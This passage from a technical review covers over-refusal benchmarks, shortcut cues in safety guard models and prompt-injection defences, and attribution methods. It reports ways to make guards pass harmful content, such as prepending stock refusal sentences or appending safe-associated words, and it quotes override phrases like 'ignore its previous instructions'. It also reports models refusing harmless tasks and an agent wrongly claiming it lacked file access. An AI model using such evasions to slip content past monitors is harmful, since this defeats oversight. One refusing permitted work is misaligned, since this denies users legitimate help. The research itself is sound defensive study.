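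These rewrites change far more than one feature. One example of a good rewrite asks for help making a realistic prop knife for a play, which is very different from a request to kill someone. Judged against expert labels, the voting also let through 16% of harmful prompts and discarded 4% of safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 rewrites were harmful before the vote, 16 harmful and 864 safe ones would remain, a harmful share of 1.8%. Cui and colleagues put the starting share below a tenth, so the real figure is probably lower.

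Even so, 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. The hard subset consists of prompts that strong models refuse, and these tend to be the harmful ones, so some of the apparent over-refusals may be correct refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts.

For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write requests that look harmful but aren't, while a second judged whether they were really unsafe and sent back comments. They kept a request only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a further check found it harmless. The collection has about 16,000 requests in 44 categories, with 15,000 for training and 1,100 for testing. Human annotators reviewed the test requests and kept those that seem sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. Röttger and colleagues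 required XSTest prompts to be "clearly safe", so refusing one is often a less defensible mistake than refusing a FalseReject prompt.

OR-Bench and FalseReject measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts, but they don't pair each prompt with a near-identical harmful one, so they can't show whether a single feature changed the decision. The FalseReject prompts and the OR-Bench hard subset consist of requests that some model had already refused, so their scores are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often models refuse harmless requests from ordinary users.

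### How recent models score

In August 2026, Jordan sent each prompt once to six models and counted a response as a refusal only when two judge models agreed that it was one. All figures are percentages of prompts refused. The last column covers StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, so a high figure there is good.

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject, test set | StrongREJECT |
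|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, own refusals | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

Claude Opus 5 has two rows because a separate classifier stops some prompts before the model finishes a reply. Counting those blocks moves it from the lowest refusal rate on the OR-Bench hard subset to the fourth lowest of six. GPT-5.6 Sol also had blocks, 146 across all 7,664 prompts in the study, but its row doesn't count them.

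XSTest barely separates these models any more. Their own refusal rates differ by at most 2.4 points, or six prompts. FalseReject still separates them, though scores on it have improved since 2025, when Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the prompts.

Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models from 2024 and earlier, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). Newer results suggest that the two rates don't always rise by similar amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses more than Gemini 3 Flash on both kinds of prompt, by 2.9 percentage points on the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and by 25.8 points on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset.

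Jordan also ran two experiments that come closer to real paired tests. The first used 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, and in 263 cases the model then complied every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, ordinary variation would have produced about 29 such cases, so the topic alone evidently didn't trigger these refusals. The second experiment changed only who stood to benefit from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. Of the 88 pairs with usable ratings, 56 had the same refusal rate in both versions, 15 had a higher rate in the helpful version and 17 had a lower one. The pairs that differed split almost evenly, as expected if the change didn't matter.

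### Training on prompts that look alike

Developers can also train on such prompts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a general instruction set, with and without their own examples. The answers in those examples explain which readings of a request are safe. For Llama 3 8B, adding the examples raised the share of FalseReject test prompts that got a useful, safe answer from 57.4% to 98.8%. On the OR-Bench hard subset, the share rose from 44.6% to 64.7%, and safety on four sets of harmful prompts did not fall. The gain was about twice as large on FalseReject, whose test prompts came from the same source as the added examples, so the model probably learned something about their style as well as about harm.

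*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware, describes a guard model trained on about 1.26 million prompts, many of them in harmful and harmless versions that share a topic and vocabulary. For example, someone asking about accelerants might want to commit arson or to investigate it. The smaller version of the guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks and had an average F1 score of 90.9. The training also included disguised attacks, everyday harmless prompts and translations into many languages, so we can't tell from these scores how much the pairs contributed.

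Training on edited prompts can create a new shortcut. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-certainty. Translating both prompts in each pair removes that clue. For the same reason, the developers put the same role-play framings and code blocks around harmful and harmless prompts.

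The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how many safe prompts a model answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions plus 256 harmful requests with refusals. When each refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, the trained model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they deleted the apology and kept the reason, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. In a separate comparison, the model answered 80% of the safe prompts when the reasons named the specific act, and 66% when they were vague. Kim and Kim think that repeating one apology after every harmful request teaches a model to connect the apology with alarming words. Their method needs no harmless twins, but it makes the model slightly less safe.

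### Where paired tests go wrong

An edit can change more than the tester meant it to. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes 60 pairs of images that were supposed to differ in one small area. Only 14 pairs were identical everywhere else, because the image-editing model had altered other parts of the picture. In text, softening the language often makes the harm less obvious. If a guard allows the reworded question about the neighbour's tea, it may depend on the word "kill", or the new wording may be less clear. Testers can ask people who haven't seen the original to label each edited prompt, and drop the pairs whose labels are wrong or disputed.

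A test made up only of harmless prompts rewards a model that refuses nothing. The first Mistral 7B chat model, with no safety instructions, fully refused just 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. If a test has only harmful prompts, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model until it complied with almost none of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. To check that the model wasn't simply refusing everything, the paper also tested it on XSTest, where it refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts.

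Published pairs also end up in training data. HaloGuard's sources include nearly 21,000 records under XSTest's name, although the original has 450 prompts. A good XSTest score would therefore be weak evidence that HaloGuard responds to harm rather than to particular words. Developers who split their own data at random face a similar problem, because one half of a pair can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. HaloGuard's developers avoid this by keeping both halves, along with all their translations and variants, in the same set.

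Testers check only the cues they think of, which is the hardest limit to overcome. Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal a model's specific weaknesses, but that passing it doesn't establish a general strength. Claude Opus 5 refused almost none of XSTest's safe prompts, yet it refused 64.0% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models can simulate environments in text. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2% of them, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused about 41%. Anthropic's stated reason for 99.4% of these refusals was a restriction on harmful cyber content.

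In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused so many biomedical questions that it ranked last by raw score on several benchmarks, though it ranked first on the questions it answered. Three other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks.

If most GlobeBench items are harmless, as one would expect of a simulation benchmark, security vocabulary is a plausible trigger for the refusals. A tester could check by replacing the security terms in the refused items with neutral ones, then comparing how many refusals turn into answers with how many do so after a control edit to other words.

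## Wrong cues learned by guard models and injection defences

Testers can find cues to try in a paired test by looking in the safeguard's training data for features that nearly always appear with the same label, since these are likely shortcuts. Researchers have found such shortcuts in guard models and prompt injection defences, and in a few cases have traced them to how developers collected the data.

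### How a shortcut enters a classifier

WildGuard, an open guard model from 2024, is a useful case because its training set, WildGuardMix, is public. It judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, collected responses by sending each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. They then had GPT-4 label the responses and recategorised any whose label didn't match the intended one.

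This method produces few refusals that are also harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training data for the guard model GuardReasoner.

| Responses to harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
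| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train without checking whether a response contained anything dangerous.

Most of the individual labels are sensible, since a plain refusal does no harm. But a response can apologise and then give a bomb recipe anyway, and a guard that has learned to treat refusals as safe may let it through. The table counts responses labelled as refusals, not responses that contain a refusal phrase, so some of the 8,341 harmful responses in WildGuardMix may contain such a phrase.

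Training favours keeping such a rule once the classifier has learned it. The usual penalty for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Each example puts pressure on the classifier's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a cue gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 examples, and a classifier that relies on it has p = 0.99 on those and p = 0.01 on the other 50. The 950 examples together exert a pressure of only 950 × 0.01 = 9.5, so they do little to teach the classifier anything better. The 50 exceptions exert 50 × 0.99 = 49.5.

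*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this effect and adds that the classifier then overfits (roughly, memorises) the exceptions. If the data contain no exceptions, as with the refusals in WildGuardMix, training does not push the classifier to do even that.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. The intended rule is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input alone gives the answer. The data also contain a simpler cue that is correlated with the label. This cue competes with the intended rule during training and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when its correlation with the label is at its maximum. Guard models are far larger and usually start from language models that already contain a lot of information about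 harm, so the theorem doesn't show what any particular guard has learned.

### Questions, commands and keywords

In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. Tasawong and colleagues measured how strongly each word w goes with a label y by its local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y | w) is the share of the word's appearances that have the label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. Suppose half of all words come from safe prompts. If "what" makes up 2% of all words and 90% of its appearances are in safe prompts, its score for the safe label is 0.018 × log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.011. A rare word that makes up 0.01% of all words and appears only in safe prompts scores 0.0001 × log 2, or about 0.00007. The measure therefore favours common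 words, which affect many training examples. The question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can" scored highest for the safe label.

Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether such words affect two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard. They first made meaningless strings of up to 100 of the words most associated with the harmful label. The strings contained no request, but both guards generally blocked more of them as the number of words grew, compared with strings of random words.

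The second experiment added words associated with safe prompts to the end of 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. NemoGuard let through as many as 135 of them, and WildGuard 20. At their usual detection rates on OR-Bench, NemoGuard would have missed about 40 without the added words, and WildGuard about 5. The additions thus changed about 14% of NemoGuard's verdicts and 2% of WildGuard's.

The researchers also ran six guards on six public test sets and compared WildGuard's results with the wording of each set. In WildGuard's training data, safe-associated words make up 33.0% of the average safe prompt.

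| Test set | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harmful prompts caught by WildGuard | WildGuard's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard raises false alarms when safe prompts lack the words it learned to associate with safety. The top two rows support this conclusion, but in the other four, alarms are more accurate on the sets with fewer such words. The last column also depends on how many harmful prompts each set contains and how difficult its safe prompts are. The safe prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset are difficult by design. XSTest's result is also hard to interpret, because Rao and colleagues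 modelled some of WildGuard's training prompts on XSTest's ten categories.

XSTest shows that WildGuard can't be relying on safe-associated and harmful-associated words alone. In XSTest's harmful prompts, an average of 36.2% of the words are safe-associated and 13.5% are harmful-associated. A guard that only weighed the two kinds of words against each other would miss most of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5%.

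To reduce the influence of keywords without retraining, Tasawong and colleagues used a method called counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted part of the guard's score for the shuffled version:

adjusted score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

In this formula, f is the guard's raw score, λ is a weight based on how many keywords the prompt contains, and α sets the strength of the correction. Correcting fully for harmful-associated words raised the share of WildGuard's alarms that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words instead raised the share of harmful prompts caught to 95.0% and lowered the share of correct alarms to 65.1%.

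Raising or lowering the score at which the guard fires would produce much the same trade-off, so the result doesn't show that the guard got better at recognising harm. The best F1 score in the experiment was only 1.2 points above the original. One likely reason is that a shuffled prompt still contains words such as "threats", which are real but imperfect evidence of harm, so the correction removes good evidence along with bad.

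### Refusal phrases in harmful responses

Feng and colleagues tested the refusal cue more directly by adding one sentence to the start of each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. Three of the added sentences were stock refusals based on the most common ones in WildGuardMix. The other three were controls with no refusal: one introduced an answer, one mentioned safety and one stated an unrelated fact. The harmful content stayed in place, so the correct verdict was still "harmful".

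The failure rate is the share of the 282 responses that a guard first labelled harmful, then harmless after at least one of the three additions. The last column gives the rate after a repair that Feng and colleagues tried on seven of the nine guards.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences | Refusal sentences, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
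| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not disclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | not disclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | not disclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | not disclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | not tried |
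| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% | not tried |

The effect grew as the added refusal became more complete, from 4.6% for a short fragment to 37.7% for the fullest version. WildGuard had caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses without an added refusal, so 37.7% is more than half of its correct verdicts. A fragment with no refusal changed nothing. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to the expression of a refusal, and not just to one word that refusals contain.

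Mistaking these responses for refusals probably explains only some of WildGuard's changed verdicts. WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether a response refuses, and when an added sentence changed the harm verdict to "harmless", the refusal verdict also changed to "refusal" in 61.6% of cases. In most of the other cases, the guard presumably still classed the response as compliance with a harmful request but called it harmless anyway.

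Larger guards were generally less affected than smaller ones from the same family. For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the refusal sentences caused only about two percentage points more failures than the control sentences, or about six responses out of 282, which is weak evidence of a shortcut. Llama Guard 3 8B failed more often, 23.9% of the time, when the refusal came at the end of responses in another test set. But Feng and colleagues tested the control sentences only at the start of responses, so it is unclear how much of that came from the refusal itself.

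The two Nemotron guards were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the controls. Their training set, Aegis2, includes 5,200 safe responses written by a language model. Some refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible harm or change the subject. Many of these responses contain no stock refusal phrase, so the phrase is a less useful sign of safety for a guard trained on them.

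This explanation is plausible and fits the order of the results, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training. A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the extra responses.

### Switching off the parts that carry the shortcut

The repair disables parts of a guard without retraining the rest. A language model contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process it at each position. Feng and colleagues gave every head and neuron an on/off switch and looked for the setting M that minimised

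L = 10 × L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_size

The first term is low when the parts left on reproduce the guard's correct verdicts. The second is low when the guard reproduces its mistaken verdicts with only the discarded parts on. The third keeps the discarded set small. For most guards, the researchers used 300 cases from WildGuardMix in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary responses so that the guard would still recognise real refusals. They then permanently disabled the discarded parts, which ranged from 0.7% of the total in Qwen3Guard 8B to 8.6% in WildGuard.

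Across the seven guards, the mean failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also worked on cases the search had not used. The mean rate fell from 12.2% to 2.8% when the refusal came at the end of the response, and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, a separate set of responses. Failure rates for the GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, fell by only about half.

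A low failure rate can also be a sign of damage, because a guard that catches few harmful responses has few correct verdicts to lose. When Feng and colleagues disabled only neurons in WildGuard, its failure rate dropped to zero, but it then caught just 30.1% of harmful responses. The full repair avoided this damage, and six of the seven guards caught more harmful responses than before the repair.

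That improvement raises the possibility that the guards became harder to flip because they now call more things harmful. WildGuard's published scores imply that the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 87% to 81%. However, Qwen3Guard 0.6B caught slightly fewer harmful responses after the repair, but its failure rate fell from 8.9% to 0.4%, so greater readiness to raise an alarm can't be the whole explanation. The five guards that report refusals also recognised real refusals about as well as before, with F1 scores that changed by at most 2.1 points.

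### Position, trigger words and topic in injection defences

Defences against prompt injection are often trained on obvious attacks, such as text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of defence on harmless inputs: StruQ and SecAlign, which train the language model itself to disregard planted instructions, and prompt guards, which are guard models that look for injection attacks. The study reports that refusals rose to as much as 90% because of where text appeared and by as much as 50% because of trigger words, and that accuracy fell by up to 40% on unfamiliar topics. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these figures than for others.

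In the position test, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused the first question 6.0% of the time and the second 90.0% of the time. For Mistral trained with SecAlign, the rates were 1.1% and 89.6%. Li and colleagues counted any reply without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of these may have been muddled replies rather than actual refusals.

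The 89.6% for Mistral is also better evidence of a wrong cue than the Llama result, because the Mistral prompt kept both questions in the same instruction. The Llama prompt put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to give instructions priority over the contents of data fields. A model that ignores a question there may be doing roughly what its designers intended, even though the prompt asked for both answers. In a follow-up with five questions per prompt, ordinary Mistral kept answering at a steady rate, while the StruQ version answered far less often from the second question onwards.

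The trigger-word test used 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, a test set introduced in *InjecGuard* (2024). Each prompt contains three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". The table shows how often five prompt guards flagged harmless prompts.

| Prompt guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | NotInject prompts | NotInject prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
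| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The reported rise of up to 50% is LakeraGuard's increase of 49.4 percentage points between the first two columns. Those columns come from different prompts, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of adding a word. In the paired test in the last two columns, removing the trigger words lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only about 11 points, so most of its increase must have another cause, such as the subject matter of the NotInject prompts. ProtectAIv2 shows much clearer keyword bias, because removing the words lowered its rate by 30 points. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts of every kind, so they are poor detectors whatever cue they use.

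The evidence for topic as a wrong cue is the weakest. Li and colleagues compared models on three exams in subjects such as science and mathematics, which are far from the attacks in the defences' training data. They report accuracy losses of up to 40% in their abstract, but the largest loss in their results for this test is 18.8 percentage points, averaged over the three exams. They also didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. The trained models wrote shorter answers, so they may have lost accuracy by reasoning less on every topic.

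### Agents that fail before any attack could reach them

Later work tested the same training methods on agents. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave models 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. They recorded the agent's first action separately because no tool has returned any text at that point, so the agent cannot have read a planted instruction.

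| Model and defence | Valid first action | Refused | Malformed output | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, none | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
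| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The StruQ and SecAlign models failed at the first step on roughly 47% to 77% of the tasks, compared with about 3% for models without a defence. One task was to find a quarterly report in a documents folder. Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the file tools, and gave the same answer on every retry.

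Li and Zhao attribute all of these failures to shortcut learning. That explanation fits SecAlign, whose models refused harmless tasks when there was no attack. StruQ's failures were mostly commands that the agent's software couldn't read, which suggests a lost ability to write valid commands more than a mistaken judgement about danger. Li and Zhao removed StruQ's formatting tags before reading each command and inspected the failures by hand, so a simple format mismatch probably wasn't the cause.

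An agent that fails at the first step can still finish the task if it is able to try again. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but finished 80.4% of them, only 6.2 points below the undefended model. Mistral with SecAlign, however, finished just one task. Meta SecAlign, Meta's own version of the defence, barely reduced performance on either measure. It uses a newer model and different training data, and it's unclear which of these differences helped, but this type of defence evidently doesn't have to severely impair an agent.

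The study also includes 61 harmless technical texts with trigger words such as "override" and "bypass". Llama 3 with StruQ refused about 70% of them, whether or not they were about security. With SecAlign, it refused 1 of the 30 general texts and 14 of the 31 about security. Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign learned to react to trigger words combined with security vocabulary. It may instead react to the vocabulary alone, and they could have tested this with security texts that contain no trigger words. They picked the 61 texts to expose false refusals, so a company should expect much lower refusal rates on ordinary documentation.

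### Guards that resist one cue, and repairs that only partly transfer

A guard can resist one wrong cue and be badly misled by another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general-purpose guards on NotInject's harmless prompts. With three trigger words in each prompt, WildGuard flagged 2.7%, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite 10.6%, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Trigger words barely affected WildGuard, but it was by far the most sensitive to refusal phrases, so a tester who tried only trigger words would have missed its largest known weakness.

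These guards look for harmful content in general, so words associated with injection attacks should matter less to them than to a prompt guard. ShieldGemma may also have scored perfectly because it rarely fires. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, its 9B version caught only 66.2% of harmful prompts on average, the lowest rate among the six guards tested.

Developers who find a wrong cue often add harmless training examples that contain it. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this repair on injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. Before the repair, a detector with an F1 score above 98% on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of 872 harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They then expanded the training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on 600 test prompts written in a similar way, but remained common on the public prompts.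 Adding more examples of the same kind did not close the gap.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. Shire and Kim trained each of their three types of detector five times and tried every threshold. No detector kept its F1 score at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The detectors had probably learned what the added examples looked like, much as the models trained on FalseReject improved most on prompts from the same source. Training examples that match the public prompts might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try them.

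## Tracing a decision to words in the input and to stated reasons

A tester can search training data for suspicious cues only if the developer has published it, and the developers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard haven't. Without the data, the tester can still examine how a guard handles a single prompt. Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the decision. Some safeguards also write out a reason for each decision, which the tester can check.

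### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest form of attribution needs only repeated runs of the guard. The tester deletes one word from the prompt, runs the guard again and records how far the block score falls. This score is the guard's estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. Suppose a guard blocks anything that scores above 0.5 and gives 0.91 to "How do I kill a frozen Python process?"

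| Deleted word | Block score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| How | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| kill | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| frozen | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Python | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| process | 0.96 | −0.05 |

If f is the block score and x is the prompt, the attribution for word i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The word "kill" accounts for nearly all of the score. "Python" and "process" make the request harmless, but they lower the score by only 0.03 and 0.05, so this guard hardly uses them.

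A chatbot has no block score, so the tester needs another number. The most direct is the share of many runs in which the chatbot refuses. The probability that a reply begins with "I can't" takes less computation, but Habibi and colleagues found it a mediocre predictor of refusal for the small Llama model they studied.

Deleting one word at a time, like any other single edit, misses the words that trigger a guard when a prompt contains several that are each enough on their own. Suppose a guard scores a prompt 0.9 if it contains "kill", "bomb" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. If a prompt contains both words, deleting either one leaves the score at 0.9, so each word gets an attribution of zero.

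Shapley values come from the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. They avoid this problem by adding the words back in every possible order and averaging how much each one raises the score:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, and S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i. In the example, adding "kill" raises the score by 0.8 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after "bomb", so "kill" gets the average, 0.4. "Bomb" also gets 0.4, and the two add up to the full 0.8.

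But each word would also get a Shapley value of 0.4 if the guard fired only when both words were present. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish a guard that fires on either word from one that needs both. Deletion can, because it gives each word 0 when either word is enough and 0.8 when both are needed.

Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt of n words takes 2ⁿ runs of the guard, which is 256 for eight words and more than a million for 20. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates the values from a sample of those runs. Both approaches assume that the guard's score for a fragment such as "kill Python" is meaningful.

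Integrated gradients use the model's internal calculations instead of deletions. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank input, often all zeros, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each number along the way. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

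A_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

where b is the blank input, α runs from 0 at the blank to 1 at the real input, and a word's attribution is the sum over its numbers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the method as an extension of Shapley values from inputs that are either present or absent to inputs that vary continuously.

If the score changes smoothly along the path, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. The tester needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The tester also has to run the model forwards and backwards at every step. Nguyen's main experiment typically uses 20 to 200 steps, so a long prompt takes far less computation than it would with exact Shapley values.

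### A pass mark for attribution

To turn attribution into a test, the tester marks the words that carry the harm before running the guard, then measures the share of attribution that falls on them. With H for the set of marked words, and counting only words that push towards a block,

share = Σ_{i in H} max(a_i, 0) / Σ_i max(a_i, 0)

Suppose the prompt is "Write instructions for poisoning my neighbour" and the tester marks "poisoning" and "neighbour". The guard blocks the prompt, and deletion gives these attributions:

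| Word | Attribution | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.35 | no |
| instructions | 0.15 | no |
| for | 0.00 | no |
| poisoning | 0.20 | yes |
| my | 0.00 | no |
| neighbour | 0.10 | yes |

The marked words' share of the attribution is 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%. If the pass mark is 70%, the guard fails even though its verdict is correct. Two of the six words are marked, so attribution spread evenly over the prompt would already give 33%. Most of this guard's score comes from the prompt being a command, a cue that Tasawong and colleagues found in WildGuard's training data.

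The check can't catch a shortcut that is also one of the marked words. A guard that fires on the word "kill" alone would put all its attribution on that word in "How do I kill my neighbour?" and pass, so the tester still needs a paired test.

### EVOREFUSE

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, used attribution to study why models refuse harmless requests. To find prompts that reliably cause such refusals, they first ran an evolutionary search. GPT-4o rewrote each starting prompt by adding a misleading context, sensitive words or extreme emotion, then judged the rewrites and discarded any that were actually harmful. The search scored the rest by how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to refuse them and how confident the model was in its replies, then combined the best ones and repeated the process. It occasionally kept a lower-scoring prompt to avoid getting stuck.

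This produced 582 test prompts from 800 starting instructions. Three human annotators rated about 93% of them safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B, the model the search had targeted, refused 65% of them, compared with 13% of XSTest's safe prompts. Other models also refused these prompts more often than XSTest's. Claude 3.5 refused 74% (19% on XSTest), GPT-4o 27% (8%) and Mistral 7B 12% (none).

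Wu and colleagues then used gradients to measure how sensitive Llama's refusals were to each word. Words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" ranked highest. To check this, they rewrote some prompts by hand. Llama refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavor", but complied when the cake was "bold" and could "burst with flavor". It also refused a question about how to "bomb the test at school", but answered when "bomb" became "fail".

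The rewrites are better evidence than the gradients because they show the decision changing. But they are a small set of chosen examples, and some change more than one thing. The cake rewrite removed two alarming words at once, and replacing "overpower someone" with "impress someone" in another prompt changed the meaning as well as the tone. The result also follows partly from how the prompts were made, since the program added sensitive words as one way to make them harder.

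A training experiment in the same study further supports the idea that the refusals come from a learned shortcut. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a safety dataset alone raised its refusals on XSTest's safe prompts from 11% to 47%, and on the new test set from 65% to 93%. When Wu and colleagues added 3,000 harmless prompts made by their method, with helpful answers, the rates fell to 6% and 32%. The model still refused 96% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but the added prompts reduced its refusals of those in JailBreakV from 81% to 74%. But the harmless prompts share topics as well as keywords with harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that individual words were the whole cause.

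### XSB and three repairs

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built a test set that lets them grade attribution methods. The Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB) has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, each with a list of the words most likely to cause a refusal. The researchers computed attributions for refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and compared the highlighted words with the listed ones. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and deletion 0.71.

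These figures measure agreement with what people expected, not with what caused the refusals, so a method that highlighted the most alarming word in every prompt would score well. Accuracy also needs a baseline. If one word in eight is marked and accuracy is calculated over all words, a method that highlights nothing scores 0.875.

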